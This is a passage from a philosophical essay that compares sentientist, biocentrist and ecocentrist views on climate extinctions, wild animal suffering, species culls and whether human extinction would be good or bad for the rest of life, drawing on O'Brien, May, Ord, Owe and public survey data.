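Warming also threatens species with extinction. Urban's *Climate change extinctions* combines 485 studies and estimates that 2.7% of species would be threatened at 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, about 5% at 2.7°C, 14.9% at 4.3°C and 29.7% at 5.4°C. Svoboda and Haqq-Misra reply that many non-anthropocentrists don't value diversity for its own sake, and that warm periods in the Earth's history have tended to have more kinds of life. But new species take far longer to evolve than the present warming will take to eliminate old ones.

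An ecocentrist therefore has good reason to reject their conclusion. She values the species and ecosystems that exist now, so extra growth among common weeds does not make up for a lost reef. A biocentrist can't dismiss it so easily, because for her a species matters only through its members, and a thriving weed is as good as a thriving orchid. Her best reply is that the evidence for a gain is weak. She might also care how the gain came about. Taylor's ethic is mainly about respect for organisms, and most people would not think it respectful to poison some of their neighbours, even if this made room for a larger number of newcomers.

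For a sentientist, plants matter only because of what they do for animals. More plants may well feed more animals, but whether that is good depends on what the animals' lives are like. Jeff Sebo, in *Animals and climate change* (2017), places the problem of wild animals and climate change at the intersection of "some of the hardest problems" in science and philosophy.

### O'Brien's argument about wild animals

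Wild animal suffering is the harm wild animals undergo from hunger, disease, predation and early death. The philosopher Gary O'Brien (2024) argues in *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism* that longtermists should make it one of their central concerns. He starts from a standard argument for longtermism:

1. Good and bad things matter equally whenever they happen, so an hour of intense suffering is as bad in a billion years as it is tomorrow.
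2. The future could be enormous, both in how long it lasts and in how many individuals live in it.
3. People should generally help others and do good in effective ways, as long as the cost to themselves is not too great.
4. Some things we can do now have a significant chance of making the long-term future better or worse.
5. So we ought to do what we can reasonably expect to make the long-term future go well, when this is more effective than the short-term alternatives.

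Longtermists usually have people in mind, but none of the premises mentions people. O'Brien thinks the first must apply to animals, because it is hard to see why a thousand-year delay would make a fox's pain less bad but not a child's. The second applies at least as well to animals, since there are about eight billion people but at least ten trillion wild and domestic vertebrates, and perhaps more than a quadrillion. These populations might collapse, but even a 50% chance that no animals will exist in the future only halves the number we should expect.

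Longtermists often defend the fourth premise by looking for states that would last a very long time once they began. O'Brien thinks that wild animal suffering is already such a state. Animals that can feel have existed for about half a billion years and have survived every mass extinction. Their suffering comes from natural selection, which favours parents that produce far more young than can survive, and he sees no reason for this to stop by itself. People could increase this suffering by carrying wildlife to other planets, or reduce it by developing ways to change animals' genes so that fewer of them suffer. He suggests that human survival might be good for wild animals, since no other species could help them like this.

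To show the scale of the problem, O'Brien supposes that ten trillion animals die each year and that each has only one minute of net suffering, meaning what remains after subtracting anything good. He puts the total at about 18 million years of suffering a year, though it is closer to 19 million. It is as if every person alive were in severe pain for almost three and a half minutes a day. A quadrillion deaths, which he also considers reasonable, would raise that to nearly six hours a day.

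These are meant to be low estimates. Many animals starve or die of disease over days, and small animals breed so quickly that far more die in a year than are alive at any one time. But O'Brien estimates that farmed animals now endure 16 billion years of suffering annually, roughly nine times his higher figure for wild animals and nearly 900 times his lower one. He focuses on wild animals partly because their suffering could last as long as the Earth remains habitable, while people could abolish factory farming.

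### Are most wild lives bad?

O'Brien's calculation assumes that the average wild animal has a minute more suffering than happiness. If the average animal had a minute more happiness than suffering, the same calculation would give 19 million years of happiness a year. The calculation shows how much is at stake, but it doesn't establish whether wild animals' lives are good or bad. O'Brien acknowledges that he assumes most are bad and doesn't have space to argue for it.

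Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive wild animal welfare*, challenge the main evidence for this assumption. They think that until scientists can better measure the welfare of wild animals, people on either side can only trade intuitions, which can "just as easily go in either direction". One of their arguments, according to Faunalytics' summary *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives*, is that many predators kill fairly quickly and an injured animal may go into shock that dulls the pain. This is plausible for a rabbit that a hawk kills in seconds, but less reassuring for an animal that dies slowly of parasites or thirst.

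The strongest evidence on the pessimistic side is how many animals die young. Suppose that a pair of fish produces a million hatchlings, of which two survive to breed and live for five years each. If each of the others suffers for one minute before it dies, their suffering adds up to about 1.9 years, compared with ten years of life for the two adults. If the adults are mildly content throughout, the good outweighs the bad when a hatchling's pain is three times as intense as their contentment, but not when it is ten times as intense. Nobody knows how to compare the two intensities, so even a complete count of fish would not show whether there is more good than bad in their lives.

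Newly hatched fish have tiny, unfinished brains and may not feel pain, in which case almost all the suffering in the example disappears. This matters greatly for O'Brien's estimate because most wild vertebrates are small fish. He assumes that all vertebrates can feel, but he doesn't need this to be true of every hatchling. If there is a one in ten chance that hatchlings can feel, we might count a tenth of their suffering, which would still be a lot. The same problem is much larger for insects, which are so numerous that even a small chance that they feel pain could make their welfare outweigh that of all mammals and birds combined. Some people conclude that we should worry mainly about insects, while others think something must be wrong with this way of counting.

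One could also give small animals less weight. O'Brien mentions that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse's about 70 million, or roughly 1,200 times fewer. If a minute of a mouse's pain counted only 1/1,200 as much as a minute of a person's, wild animal suffering would look much smaller. But it isn't clear why it should count for so much less. A larger brain allows a person to dread next week's operation, but a burn may hurt a mouse just as much as it hurts us.

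So O'Brien hasn't shown that wild nature contains more suffering than happiness, and his critics haven't shown the opposite. His warning against spreading wildlife to other planets depends on there being more suffering, because if most wild animals were happy, that would be a reason to spread them. His broader claim that longtermists should care about animals doesn't depend on this, since people could also make good lives better. The uncertainty also affects the argument about climate change. Svoboda and Haqq-Misra think a greener world could be better by sentientist standards because it would have more animals in it, but if most wild lives are bad, more animals could make it worse.

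### Refusing to add it up

An ecocentrist may think the whole calculation is a mistake. By Leopold's standard, we should judge a forest by its integrity, stability and beauty, not by subtracting its animals' pains from their pleasures. Predation and early death are part of how the forest works. If every acorn became an oak and every tadpole became a frog, there would soon be no forest or pond. On this view, genetically changing wolves so that they no longer hunt would destroy something valuable even if it made the average animal happier.

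One defence of this refusal is that each animal suffers for only a minute, and none experiences the total of 19 million years. But no person experiences the combined suffering of others either, and we still think it worse if a disease kills a thousand people than if it kills one. So an ecocentrist has to explain why the number of sufferers matters for people but not for wild animals.

Pain in the wild also seems to matter at least somewhat. If a harmless change let deer die painlessly when wolves caught them, without affecting how many deer died or how the wolves lived, few ecocentrists would object and most would probably welcome it. Owe's version of ecocentrism can easily accept this because it values the wellbeing of individual organisms as well as the whole. Ecocentrists disagree with O'Brien mainly over how much risk to ecosystems is worth taking to reduce suffering. He accepts that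 safe methods are probably decades away and would require a far better understanding of ecosystems, so for now he and ecocentrists could agree on much of the research.

Biocentrists have a different problem, because they think a tapeworm and the fox it lives in each have a good of their own, and curing the fox harms the worm. A biocentrist who gives them equal worth has no obvious reason to favor the fox, and Taylor thought that people should generally leave wild organisms alone. But a biocentrist who did weigh the total good and harm in nature might judge it even worse than O'Brien does. An oak can drop many thousands of acorns in its life, and nearly all of them rot or get eaten. If failing to reach its natural good is bad for an organism, then bad outcomes are much more common than good ones among plants as well as animals.

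### Killing one species to save another

O'Brien also criticises the philosopher Toby Ord for writing about animals mainly in terms of species. Ord had suggested that people might one day save species from extinction by moving them to other planets when the Earth becomes uninhabitable. O'Brien objects that this could preserve the species while condemning countless individuals to miserable lives. Ord replied online that much of his thinking about animals does concern individuals and that he was describing what humanity could achieve, not recommending it.

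The same conflict already exists on Earth. The northern spotted owl lives in old forests in the Pacific Northwest of North America, where logging has destroyed much of its habitat. Barred owls, which are larger and more aggressive, spread there from the east during the twentieth century and have been driving it out. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years.

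A sentientist has little reason to support this plan. A barred owl can presumably feel as much as a spotted owl, and if the spotted owls disappear, barred owls will live in the same woods, probably in greater numbers. Shooting barred owls causes hundreds of thousands of deaths without giving owls as a group better lives. She might also consider the mice and frogs that the dead owls would have eaten, but she would then face O'Brien's problem of working out whether those animals are better off alive. Regan would reject the plan without this calculation. He thought that animals have rights, that belonging to a rare species gives an animal no extra rights, and that sacrificing individuals for the good of the whole was "environmental fascism".

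Most ecocentrists would probably support shooting barred owls to save the spotted owl if it worked, though many would regret it. When the last spotted owl dies, its lineage ends, and no number of barred owls can replace it. But nobody would shoot speakers of a common language to save a dying one, however great the loss of the language. To accept shooting owls but not people, an ecocentrist has to say that an individual owl counts for much less than an individual person. That belief is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the idea that wholes such as species matter.

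Sentientism also has an uncomfortable result. Suppose a fire is about to kill eleven barred owls and the last ten spotted owls on Earth, and a ranger can save only one group. If nothing matters except the owls' own lives, she should save the barred owls. A sentientist can reply that people would miss the spotted owl, but that is a reason to protect the species for people's sake.

Ecocentrists can disagree about the owls. Svoboda and Haqq-Misra describe a "non-interventionist" view on which only things that exist and function independently of human interference have moral value. Barred owls may have crossed the Great Plains because settlers planted trees and put out fires there. If so, someone with this view could see the owls as a human disturbance that people should undo. If barred owls would have crossed anyway, they should probably be left alone on this view, even if the spotted owl then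 dies out. It seems odd that the lives of 450,000 owls should depend on whether settlers helped the species cross the plains.

The conflict changes when the endangered species is a plant. On San Clemente Island, off California, feral goats were eating plants that grow nowhere else, and between the 1970s and the early 1990s the US Navy removed tens of thousands of the goats, many by shooting. A sentientist will find this even harder to accept than killing owls, since the plants can't feel anything. A biocentrist who simply counts organisms might approve, because a single goat eats a great many plants. But Taylor put the duty not to harm organisms first, and a goat that eats a rare flower has done nothing wrong.

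Sometimes the conflict can be avoided. An animal protection group caught thousands of the San Clemente goats and found them homes on the mainland, which saved both the goats and the flowers. Relocation costs more, and it wouldn't work for barred owls, which would compete with spotted owls in any suitable forest nearby. But where it works, people who hold any of the three views can support it, so it makes sense to look for such options before deciding whose good to sacrifice.

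The table gives the most natural verdict of each view, although its supporters can disagree among themselves.

| Case | Sentientism | Biocentrism | Ecocentrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warmer world with more plant growth but fewer species | Better or worse depending on whether the animals in it have good lives | Possibly better, if more organisms really flourish | Worse, because species and ecosystems disappear |
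| Changing wild animals to reduce their suffering | Good if it is safe and works | Usually wrong, because predators and parasites also have a good of their own | Wrong if it disrupts ecosystems; harmless help is acceptable |
| Shooting barred owls to save spotted owls | Usually wrong, because one owl's life matters as much as another's | Usually wrong, for the same reason | Usually right if it works |
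| Shooting goats to save rare plants | Wrong unless it also benefits animals | Wrong if the duty not to harm comes first; perhaps right if only numbers count | Usually right, though moving the goats is better |

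## Whether human extinction would be good or bad for the rest of life

People have wiped out far more species than barred owls ever will, so anyone who would shoot barred owls to save spotted owls might wonder whether the rest of life would be better off without humans. Some environmentalists have said it would. Others think human extinction would be a disaster for other species too, because only people could protect them from asteroids or, much later, from the brightening Sun.

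### The case for dying out

In *Respect for Nature*, Taylor (1986) described how the Earth might recover if people vanished. Lakes and oceans would slowly become clean, and after many centuries even radioactive waste might stop doing harm. He thought that if the community of life could speak, it would probably greet the end of the human epoch with a hearty "Good riddance!"

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants people to stop having children so that humans die out. Its motto is "May we live long and die out". Les Knight, a substitute teacher from Oregon, leads the movement. In its newsletter, *These Exit Times* (1991), he predicted that as human numbers fell, the surviving wildlife would spread and each human life would become more valuable. He told the Big Issue that his main motive is the "preservation of Earth's biosphere", and he doesn't want anyone now alive to die.

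An essay on the website Human Progress quotes a 1989 newspaper article by David Graber, who later became a chief scientist in the US National Park Service. Graber valued wild species and rivers above another human body, "or a billion of them", and wrote that until people rejoin nature, "some of us can only hope for the right virus to come ...". The forum post *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* attributes the environmental case for extinction to deep ecology. But under the first principle of Naess's deep ecology platform, both human and non-human flourishing have value, which is hard to reconcile with hoping for a virus. Dave Foreman, a deep ecologist who founded the group Earth First!, wanted to return vast areas of land to nature, which requires people to leave that land but not to die out.

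Many species would gain from a slow, voluntary end to humanity. Farmland would turn back into forest or grassland, and hunting and fishing would stop. But some species would lose, because the rats, cats and stoats that people have carried to islands all over the world would stay behind. The kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, survives mainly on islands that people keep free of such predators. Invasive species were the main cause of past extinctions on islands, so the main danger there would remain after people were gone.

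How people died out would matter even more. If everyone stopped having children, people would have about a century to shut down reactors and dismantle dams, though the last of them would be too old to grow their own food. By contrast, Owe expects that a global catastrophe, whether caused by war, an asteroid or badly controlled artificial intelligence, would probably involve a mass extinction and destroy ecosystems. So even someone who would prefer a world without people has little reason to welcome most of the ways humanity might end.

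### May's comparison

The American philosopher Todd May gave a more cautious version of the case in the *New York Times*. May (2018), in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, suggested that human extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. He meant tragedy as in the theatre, where a character such as King Lear does wrong but keeps our sympathy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People cause animals an enormous amount of suffering through climate change, the destruction of habitats and factory farming, and they show no sign of stopping.
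2. People also bring things into the world that other animals can't, such as art, science and advanced reasoning.
3. These things are not worth many lives. It would be wrong to sacrifice even one innocent person to save Shakespeare's works, and if a bomb were about to go off in the Louvre, rescuers should save the visitors before the paintings.
4. So unless animals matter vastly less than people, the suffering that people cause outweighs what they contribute.

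May doesn't conclude that anyone should die, since living people have a lot to lose and people who never exist lose nothing. He is also unsure of the whole argument and calls its conclusion only "a live possibility".

The third step is weaker than it looks. Most people who refuse to kill someone to save Shakespeare's works would also refuse to kill one person to save two others, and nobody infers that two lives are worth less than one. They refuse because killing is wrong, so their refusal doesn't show that the plays are worth little. The Louvre example avoids this problem because the rescuers don't kill anyone, but neither example includes the value of people's own lives. In *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, a summary of his later book on the subject, May adds that most people's happiness outweighs their unhappiness. If so, human extinction would also prevent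 billions of good lives.

He counts it as a gain that factory-farmed chickens would never hatch and suffer, even though those chickens would not exist to enjoy the relief. He therefore can't dismiss the lost happiness of people who are never born just because they wouldn't exist to miss it. To count only the chickens, he would need the principle that preventing a bad life is good but preventing a good life is not bad. Many people find this plausible, since they think it wrong to have a child who will live in agony but don't think anyone has a duty to have a happy one. The principle is controversial, though, and much of his argument depends on it.

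The first step depends on a prediction about how people will behave. *Against Human Extinction* (Current Affairs, 2018), a reply to May, asks why people shouldn't stop destroying the world instead. May's own figures suggest that this would be easier than it sounds. Americans slaughter about eight billion chickens, 130 million pigs and 32 million cows each year, so chickens make up 98% of the total. If chickens suffer about as much as the other animals, reforming the treatment of this one species would remove most of this harm.

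May has since moved closer to this view. In Literary Hub, he describes a "moral hanging" as the position of someone who has done something terrible and will keep doing it as long as they live. Humanity is in that position only if it can't change. He now argues that cutting back on factory farming and deforestation would make human survival easier to justify, and that the thought of extinction makes these reforms more urgent. A world with kinder people could be better than both the present world and one without people.

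### An attack on a jungle trail

Lynch and Wells (1998), in *Non-Anthropocentrism?*, argued that a nature-centred ethic could lead to something much worse than a decision to have no children. They imagine someone walking along a jungle trail who sees a large animal attacking a human. The walker has a gun and is an excellent shot. Nearly everyone thinks she should shoot the animal without hesitating, though she may regret it later if the animal was rare or magnificent.

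Naess held that all organisms have an equal right to live and blossom, and that people may harm other living things only to satisfy vital needs. The walker's own vital needs are not at stake, so under his rule she should apparently do nothing. But if she considers what is best for the community of life as a whole, she might shoot the victim, because people are abundant and large predators are scarce. This would give the predator an easy meal and slightly reduce overpopulation. Lynch and Wells call this way of thinking "ecopathy". They don't accuse Naess of it, but they think his principles don't rule it out.

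One reply is that beings with equal standing can still differ in weight, so a tiger can matter for its own sake and still matter less than a person. Lynch and Wells consider the philosopher Warwick Fox's version of this reply, which gives organisms more weight the greater their capacity for rich experience. They object that a healthy wolf might then outweigh a person with a severe mental disability. This is a serious objection to Fox, but there are other ways to assign weight. Lynch and Wells give every human being the same high weight simply for being human, and compare this to helping a sister because she is your sister. A biocentrist who isn't committed to Naess's equality could do the same and still believe that tigers matter for their own sake.

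*Beyond Human Racism*, a reply in the same issue by the Australian political theorist Robyn Eckersley (1998), agreed that the walker should shoot the animal and argued that an ecocentrist can say so. A man who rescues his best friend before a woman he doesn't know is not necessarily sexist, and someone who saves a person before a tiger is not necessarily prejudiced against tigers. People show prejudice when they could meet both human and non-human needs but refuse to look for a way. With more time and help, for example, the people living near the trail could trap the animal and release it elsewhere, or teach walkers how to avoid an attack.

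For harder conflicts, Eckersley ranks needs instead of beings. A frog's need for its only pond can outweigh people's need for a ski resort without implying that frogs are more valuable than people. People also have vital needs, so an ethic that required them to sacrifice themselves for other species would exclude them from the community it is meant to protect.

This works well for the ski resort but not for the jungle trail, where the lives of both the animal and its victim may be at stake. People's right to meet their own needs explains why the victim may fight back, but not why a bystander should take the victim's side. For that, Eckersley relies on people's attachment to their own kind. That seems a perfectly good reason to me, but it doesn't come from the value of nature, so an ecocentrist needs other moral principles.

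Another reply is that a better outcome doesn't justify every way of reaching it. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to get organs for five dying patients, even though more people would survive. An ecocentrist can accept the same limit and condemn Graber's virus for the same reason as everyone else. An ecocentrist who thinks people should always do whatever has the best consequences can't give this reply. The answer she can give in the trail case, that one death makes almost no difference to the biosphere, doesn't apply to a virus that would kill everyone, so the objection remains serious for her.

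Humanity's bad record doesn't justify killing people either. The Routleys imagined a boat with room for one more, and thought it absurd that anyone should have to save Hitler rather than a wombat that had never harmed a living creature. Lynch and Wells reply that wrongdoing may earn someone punishment but doesn't lower their moral standing. Otherwise each of us would matter less every time we did something wrong. Extinction would in any case be a strange punishment, since it would fall on children who had done nothing wrong.

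Lynch and Wells conclude that wild nature has aesthetic rather than moral value. They think aesthetic value can still justify closing a national park to off-road drivers, but must give way when human survival is at stake. Eckersley thinks beauty is too unreliable a basis for conservation, because it favours mountains and koalas over swamps and insects.

None of this settles whether people should let humanity die out by having no children, since that would not kill anyone. It also leaves open whether other species have a stake in human survival.

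### The only known moral agents

A moral agent is a being that can recognise reasons for acting well and act on them. A beaver, for example, can't decide to leave a stream undammed for the sake of the trout. Ord thinks people are the only known moral agents, so if they died out, nothing would be trying to steer the future towards what is good or just. He considers this the strongest reason to protect humanity from extinction, stronger than the value of people's own lives. He doesn't know whether most of the intrinsic value in the long-term future will lie in the flourishing of people, animals or something else.

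According to O'Brien, Ord suggested in *The Precipice* (2020) that people could move species to other planets and protect them from natural extinction over evolutionary timescales. A biocentrist or an ecocentrist can accept this argument because, in it, people matter largely as a means of preserving other species.

The essay on Human Progress, first published in Quillette in 2025, emphasizes natural dangers. More than 99.9% of all species that ever lived are extinct, and nearly all of them died out before people existed. Astronomers have found over 32,000 asteroids that come near the Earth. In February 2025 they gave one of these, 2024 YR4, a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They later lowered this to 0.004%, and the asteroid was only big enough to destroy a city. The essay concludes that economic growth is good for wildlife in the long run, because only a rich and technologically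 advanced species could deflect a larger asteroid.

By a rough calculation, that run might last about 44 million years. Suppose that an asteroid like the one that ended the Cretaceous arrives once every 100 million years and kills three-quarters of all species. A perfect defence would then prevent the loss of 0.75% of species per million years on average. If people first wiped out a third of all species while getting rich enough to build it, they would have to guard the Earth for that long to prevent as many losses as they had caused. By then almost none of today's species would still exist anyway. The species that are losing now are not the ones that would benefit, although the essayist thinks that the interests of all living beings are aligned "on a long enough timeline".

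People could save far more species by preventing ordinary extinctions, which remove about half of all species every two million years. But it is unclear whether this would be good for nature. Species often die out as others replace them, so preventing every extinction would turn the Earth into something like a museum. Rolston, who values the processes that produce new species, would have reason to object. An ecocentrist might want people to stop causing extinctions without wanting them to prevent all natural ones.

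Ord's argument is strongest about the Sun, which will eventually kill everything on Earth, with no recovery, unless an intelligent species intervenes. If humans were gone, another intelligent species might evolve in time to help, since land plants probably have more than a billion years left and people appeared only 66 million years after the last dinosaurs. But in half a billion years of animal life only one species has built a spacecraft, so nobody can count on a second. One commenter on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* thinks a successor might be better than humanity, while another thinks future species might suffer more or be more destructive.

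### Many Earths

Owe's ecocentrism leads her to want more than the rescue of a few species. She thinks it would be "deeply anti-environmental" to rule out settling space if doing so could continue the story of life that began on Earth. In her view, people matter partly because they are the only species that could continue it. Many other environmentalists distrust plans to settle space, which they associate with conquest or with abandoning a ruined Earth.

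She gives three reasons for expanding into space. The first is safety, because life in several places could survive a disaster in one of them if the settlements didn't depend on each other. A base on Mars that needed supplies from Earth would add little protection. The second is that a living thing's value doesn't depend on when or where it exists, so the space beyond the Earth offers room for far more value. The third is that life should flourish as well as survive. Sending microbes to other planets might be enough to keep some life going, but a rich variety of life needs whole ecosystems. She suggests that purpose-built habitats might suit these ecosystems better than planets such as Mars, and would do less damage to existing places.

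Owe's first reason is a good one for anyone who wants life to continue. Her second is more doubtful. Someone can agree that a forest would be just as valuable on another planet without thinking that anyone should create one there. A person who loves Venice will want to protect it from flooding, but may not want ten more Venices. Leopold's standard also concerns how people should treat the biotic community they live in, and doesn't obviously require them to create new ones. Ecocentrists may therefore want to protect nature without sharing Owe's wish to produce more of it.

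She warns that if people fail to deal with climate change and the loss of wildlife now, they may lose much of what is worth taking into space, or carry the causes of the crisis with them. She also says that people would have to work out how to reduce suffering in the new ecosystems. She admits in a note that a future in which nature merges with technology could bring "utter horror".

### Would people use this power well?

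O'Brien has a different reason for thinking that human extinction would be bad for animals. If people disappeared, wild animals would move onto the land people had used, so more animals would suffer, and nobody would be left who might one day relieve that suffering. He therefore includes reducing the risk of human extinction among the causes that animal advocates might support.

May believes the opposite, that animal suffering would "radically decrease" without people. On O'Brien's own estimates, May is right about the short term. Even using O'Brien's higher figure for wild animals, farmed animals suffer about nine times as much as wild ones, and farming would end soon after humans died out. So even if wild suffering doubled, the total would fall by about four-fifths.

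O'Brien's case therefore depends on what people do later. If factory farming lasts another century and people then eliminate wild animal suffering, making up for that century would take about 880 years on his higher estimate of wild suffering and about 88,000 years on his lower one. Both periods are short compared with the time that animals may have left on Earth.

But people who could do this might also spread wildlife to other planets. They could do so deliberately, as Owe hopes, or by accident, if microbes on a spacecraft survived and eventually evolved into animals. O'Brien fears a future close to the one Owe hopes for. He calculates that lowering the chance of wildlife spreading to just one planet by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent as much expected suffering as ending all suffering on farms for over a thousand years.

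Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 10% chance of ending wild animal suffering on Earth and a 2% chance of filling ten other planets with wildlife like the Earth's. If most wild lives are bad, human survival would, in expectation, prevent a tenth of an Earth's worth of suffering and cause a fifth, so it would be bad for animals on balance. If the chance of ending suffering on Earth were 30%, it would be good for them. Nobody knows either probability, or whether most wild lives are bad.

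The record so far is not encouraging, since people built factory farms when they were richer and knew more about animals than any earlier generation. O'Brien points out that people might keep these farms even after perfecting artificial meat, because some consumers would prefer the "authentic" product. Settlers could also take farm animals to other planets and continue factory farming there after people on Earth had given it up. He proposes changing people's attitudes to animals before anyone settles space, along with strict international controls on carrying life to other worlds.

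People have sometimes made sacrifices for the sake of animals, though they often took decades to do it. Most countries have given up commercial whaling, and the United States now bans lead shot for hunting ducks. Ord's argument depends on people having a reasonable chance of improving, and these cases are some evidence that they can.

Ord thinks humanity should protect its potential first and then think "very long and hard" about how to use it. He is not convinced that wild suffering makes the biosphere bad overall. His advice to wait is sensible because extinction is permanent and would leave nobody to reconsider. But people who survive can also make permanent mistakes, since it may be impossible to remove Earth's microbes from another planet once they are thriving there. Waiting only helps if people avoid such mistakes in the meantime, and nobody alive today can make sure that their descendants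 will.

The same uncertainty gives people who care most about reducing suffering a reason not to wish for extinction. Commenters on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* note that most such people don't support causing it. One reason they give is that conflict and unsafe artificial intelligence could cause great suffering as well as extinction, so those who want to reduce suffering and those who want to prevent extinction both have reason to avert them.

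### What the public thinks

Most people don't share Graber's view. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed small samples in the United States and China. In each sample, about two-thirds or more thought human extinction within the next hundred years would be bad.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
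| United States, 2022 (185 people) | 69% | 25% | 7% |
| China, 2023 (143 people) | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| United States, 2024 (251 people) | 66% | 27% | 7% |

The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly for calling human extinction bad were the loss of human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die, all of which concern people. Those who called it good may have been thinking of other species or of human suffering.

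In earlier experiments, reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment of Parfit's to test how much of this badness comes from the deaths and how much from the end of the species. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the second difference means treating extinction as uniquely bad, because that step adds only a quarter as many deaths as the first but also ends humanity.

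The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to different versions of the question. In one version, the victims were zebras. The table shows what share of the participants who gave the expected ranking then found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
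| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors would go on to have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Nobody in the study had to choose between humanity and zebras, so the results don't show that people would rather lose humanity. Schubert and colleagues think people pay more attention to the species when the victims are zebras because they feel less for individual zebras. When the victims are human, most people think first of the individuals who die. This is some evidence that people apply the double standard behind the claim that the Earth will be fine, judging other life by whether it continues and humanity by what happens to people now alive. But even with zebras, fewer than half thought losing the last fifth was worse than losing the first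 four-fifths.

The sterility version is closest to what Knight's movement wants, although his volunteers would choose not to have children. In Britain, twice as many people found extinction uniquely bad in this version as in the one where people die. The increase in the United States was smaller and could have been due to chance. People who work or campaign to reduce existential risks answered very differently. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking in the ordinary version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder about the future.

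Most people who think human extinction would be bad don't make preventing it their first priority. Coleman and colleagues asked their 2024 American sample to rank eight social issues. On average, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

They also tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to everyone in a city of a million people. This was meant to make them notice how much more is at stake when the whole world is in danger. The typical person in this group thought a 9.5% chance of human extinction would be enough to make preventing it the top priority, compared with 20% in the other group. But when asked to divide resources between extinction and other issues, the two groups gave much the same answers. In another experiment,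 with 568 people, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to weigh the probability of an event against its stakes made no difference to priorities.

Coleman and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. Without any intervention, the average was 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, on the same scale from −3 (strongly favouring the other issues) to +3 (strongly favouring the prevention of extinction). A difference in the samples or the order of the questions seems to have affected people's answers more than either attempt at persuasion did.

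## Weighing existential risks to humanity against ecological harm

Anyone who wants to protect both humanity and the rest of life has limited time and money, so they need a way to compare human losses with ecological ones. Most measures of catastrophe are little help because they count only harm to people.

### Scales and definitions

Cascio, the futurist who wrote that the Earth will be just fine, proposed an "Apocalypse Richter Scale" that counts both human and ecological losses. He was tired of people talking about the end of the world without agreeing on how bad it would be. In the summary he gave Boing Boing, a Class 0 event devastates a region, a Class 1 event ruins civilisation without eliminating it, and a Class 5 event sterilises the planet. In a Class X event, beings far more intelligent than people take the planet apart and turn it into computers.

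The blog post *eschatological taxonomy* (2007) reproduces two entries from Cascio's classification of disasters, which rates the chances of recovery separately for humankind and ecosystems. A Class 0 disaster, such as moderate global warming or a local nuclear war, kills up to hundreds of millions of people, and both humankind and ecosystems have an excellent chance of recovering. A Class 1 disaster, such as extreme warming or a global nuclear war, kills several billion people and leaves humankind with only a moderate chance of recovering. Ecosystems still have an excellent chance, although most species already close to extinction die out.

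Two ratings are more informative than one, but the classes still put all disasters in a single order. Warming that killed half of all species but no people has no obvious place in that order, because it would be milder than Class 0 in its human toll but worse than Class 1 in its toll on other species. To rank it, we would have to decide how much each kind of loss matters.

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions avoid this difficulty by counting only humanity's loss. Ord's definition includes human extinction and other ways that "humanity's entire potential could be permanently lost". By this definition, a plague that killed every person would be an existential catastrophe even if all other species did better afterwards.

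Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, objects that what counts as humanity's potential depends on one's values. Ord wants people to make themselves safe first and work out their potential afterwards, so Kemp thinks they would be reducing risks to something they can't yet define. This is not much of a problem for extinction, which removes every option. People can protect their options without knowing which they will choose, just as parents can save for a child's education without knowing what she will study. But the objection is a good one for smaller losses. Someone who thinks humanity's potential includes living among tigers and coral reefs could count losing them as a permanent loss of part of that potential, while someone else could ignore it. Even the first person would be counting a loss to humanity, whereas Owe counts the loss to the whole Earth-life-system.

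Research for governments has a similar focus. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) consider events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale". A summary by their employer, RAND, lists ecosystem instability as one of four kinds of consequence, alongside deaths, unstable societies and reduced human capability. The study therefore takes ecological damage into account, though presumably because of its effects on civilisation.

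### Parfit's three outcomes

Schubert and colleagues tested a version of a comparison from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but that the difference between the two wars was in fact very much greater. He reasoned that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so if people survive, nearly all of human history may still be to come.

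The difference in badness between the two wars depends heavily on whether the survivors recover. If 99% of people died today, about 80 million would be left. Growing at 1% a year, they would number eight billion again in about 460 years, a tiny fraction of a billion years. If they never recovered, or died out a few centuries later, the two wars would be much closer in badness. Parfit's conclusion also requires that it is bad if good lives never begin, which is the principle May would have to reject.

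We can replace the people in Parfit's comparison with species, so that none die out in the first outcome, 99% do in the second, and all do in the third. Someone who cares about the continuation of life should agree with Parfit that going from the second outcome to the third is worse than going from the first to the second, because evolution could start again from the survivors of a 99% loss, but a total loss would leave none. Recovery from a 99% loss would presumably take longer than it did after the end-Permian extinction, but even if it took 100 million years, most of the time that plants have left on Earth would still remain.

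Someone who cares about the species that exist now should say the opposite, because the first step destroys 99 times as many of them as the second, and she was not trying to protect new species that might evolve later. Similarly, for someone who cares only about people now alive, the first war is almost as bad as the second.

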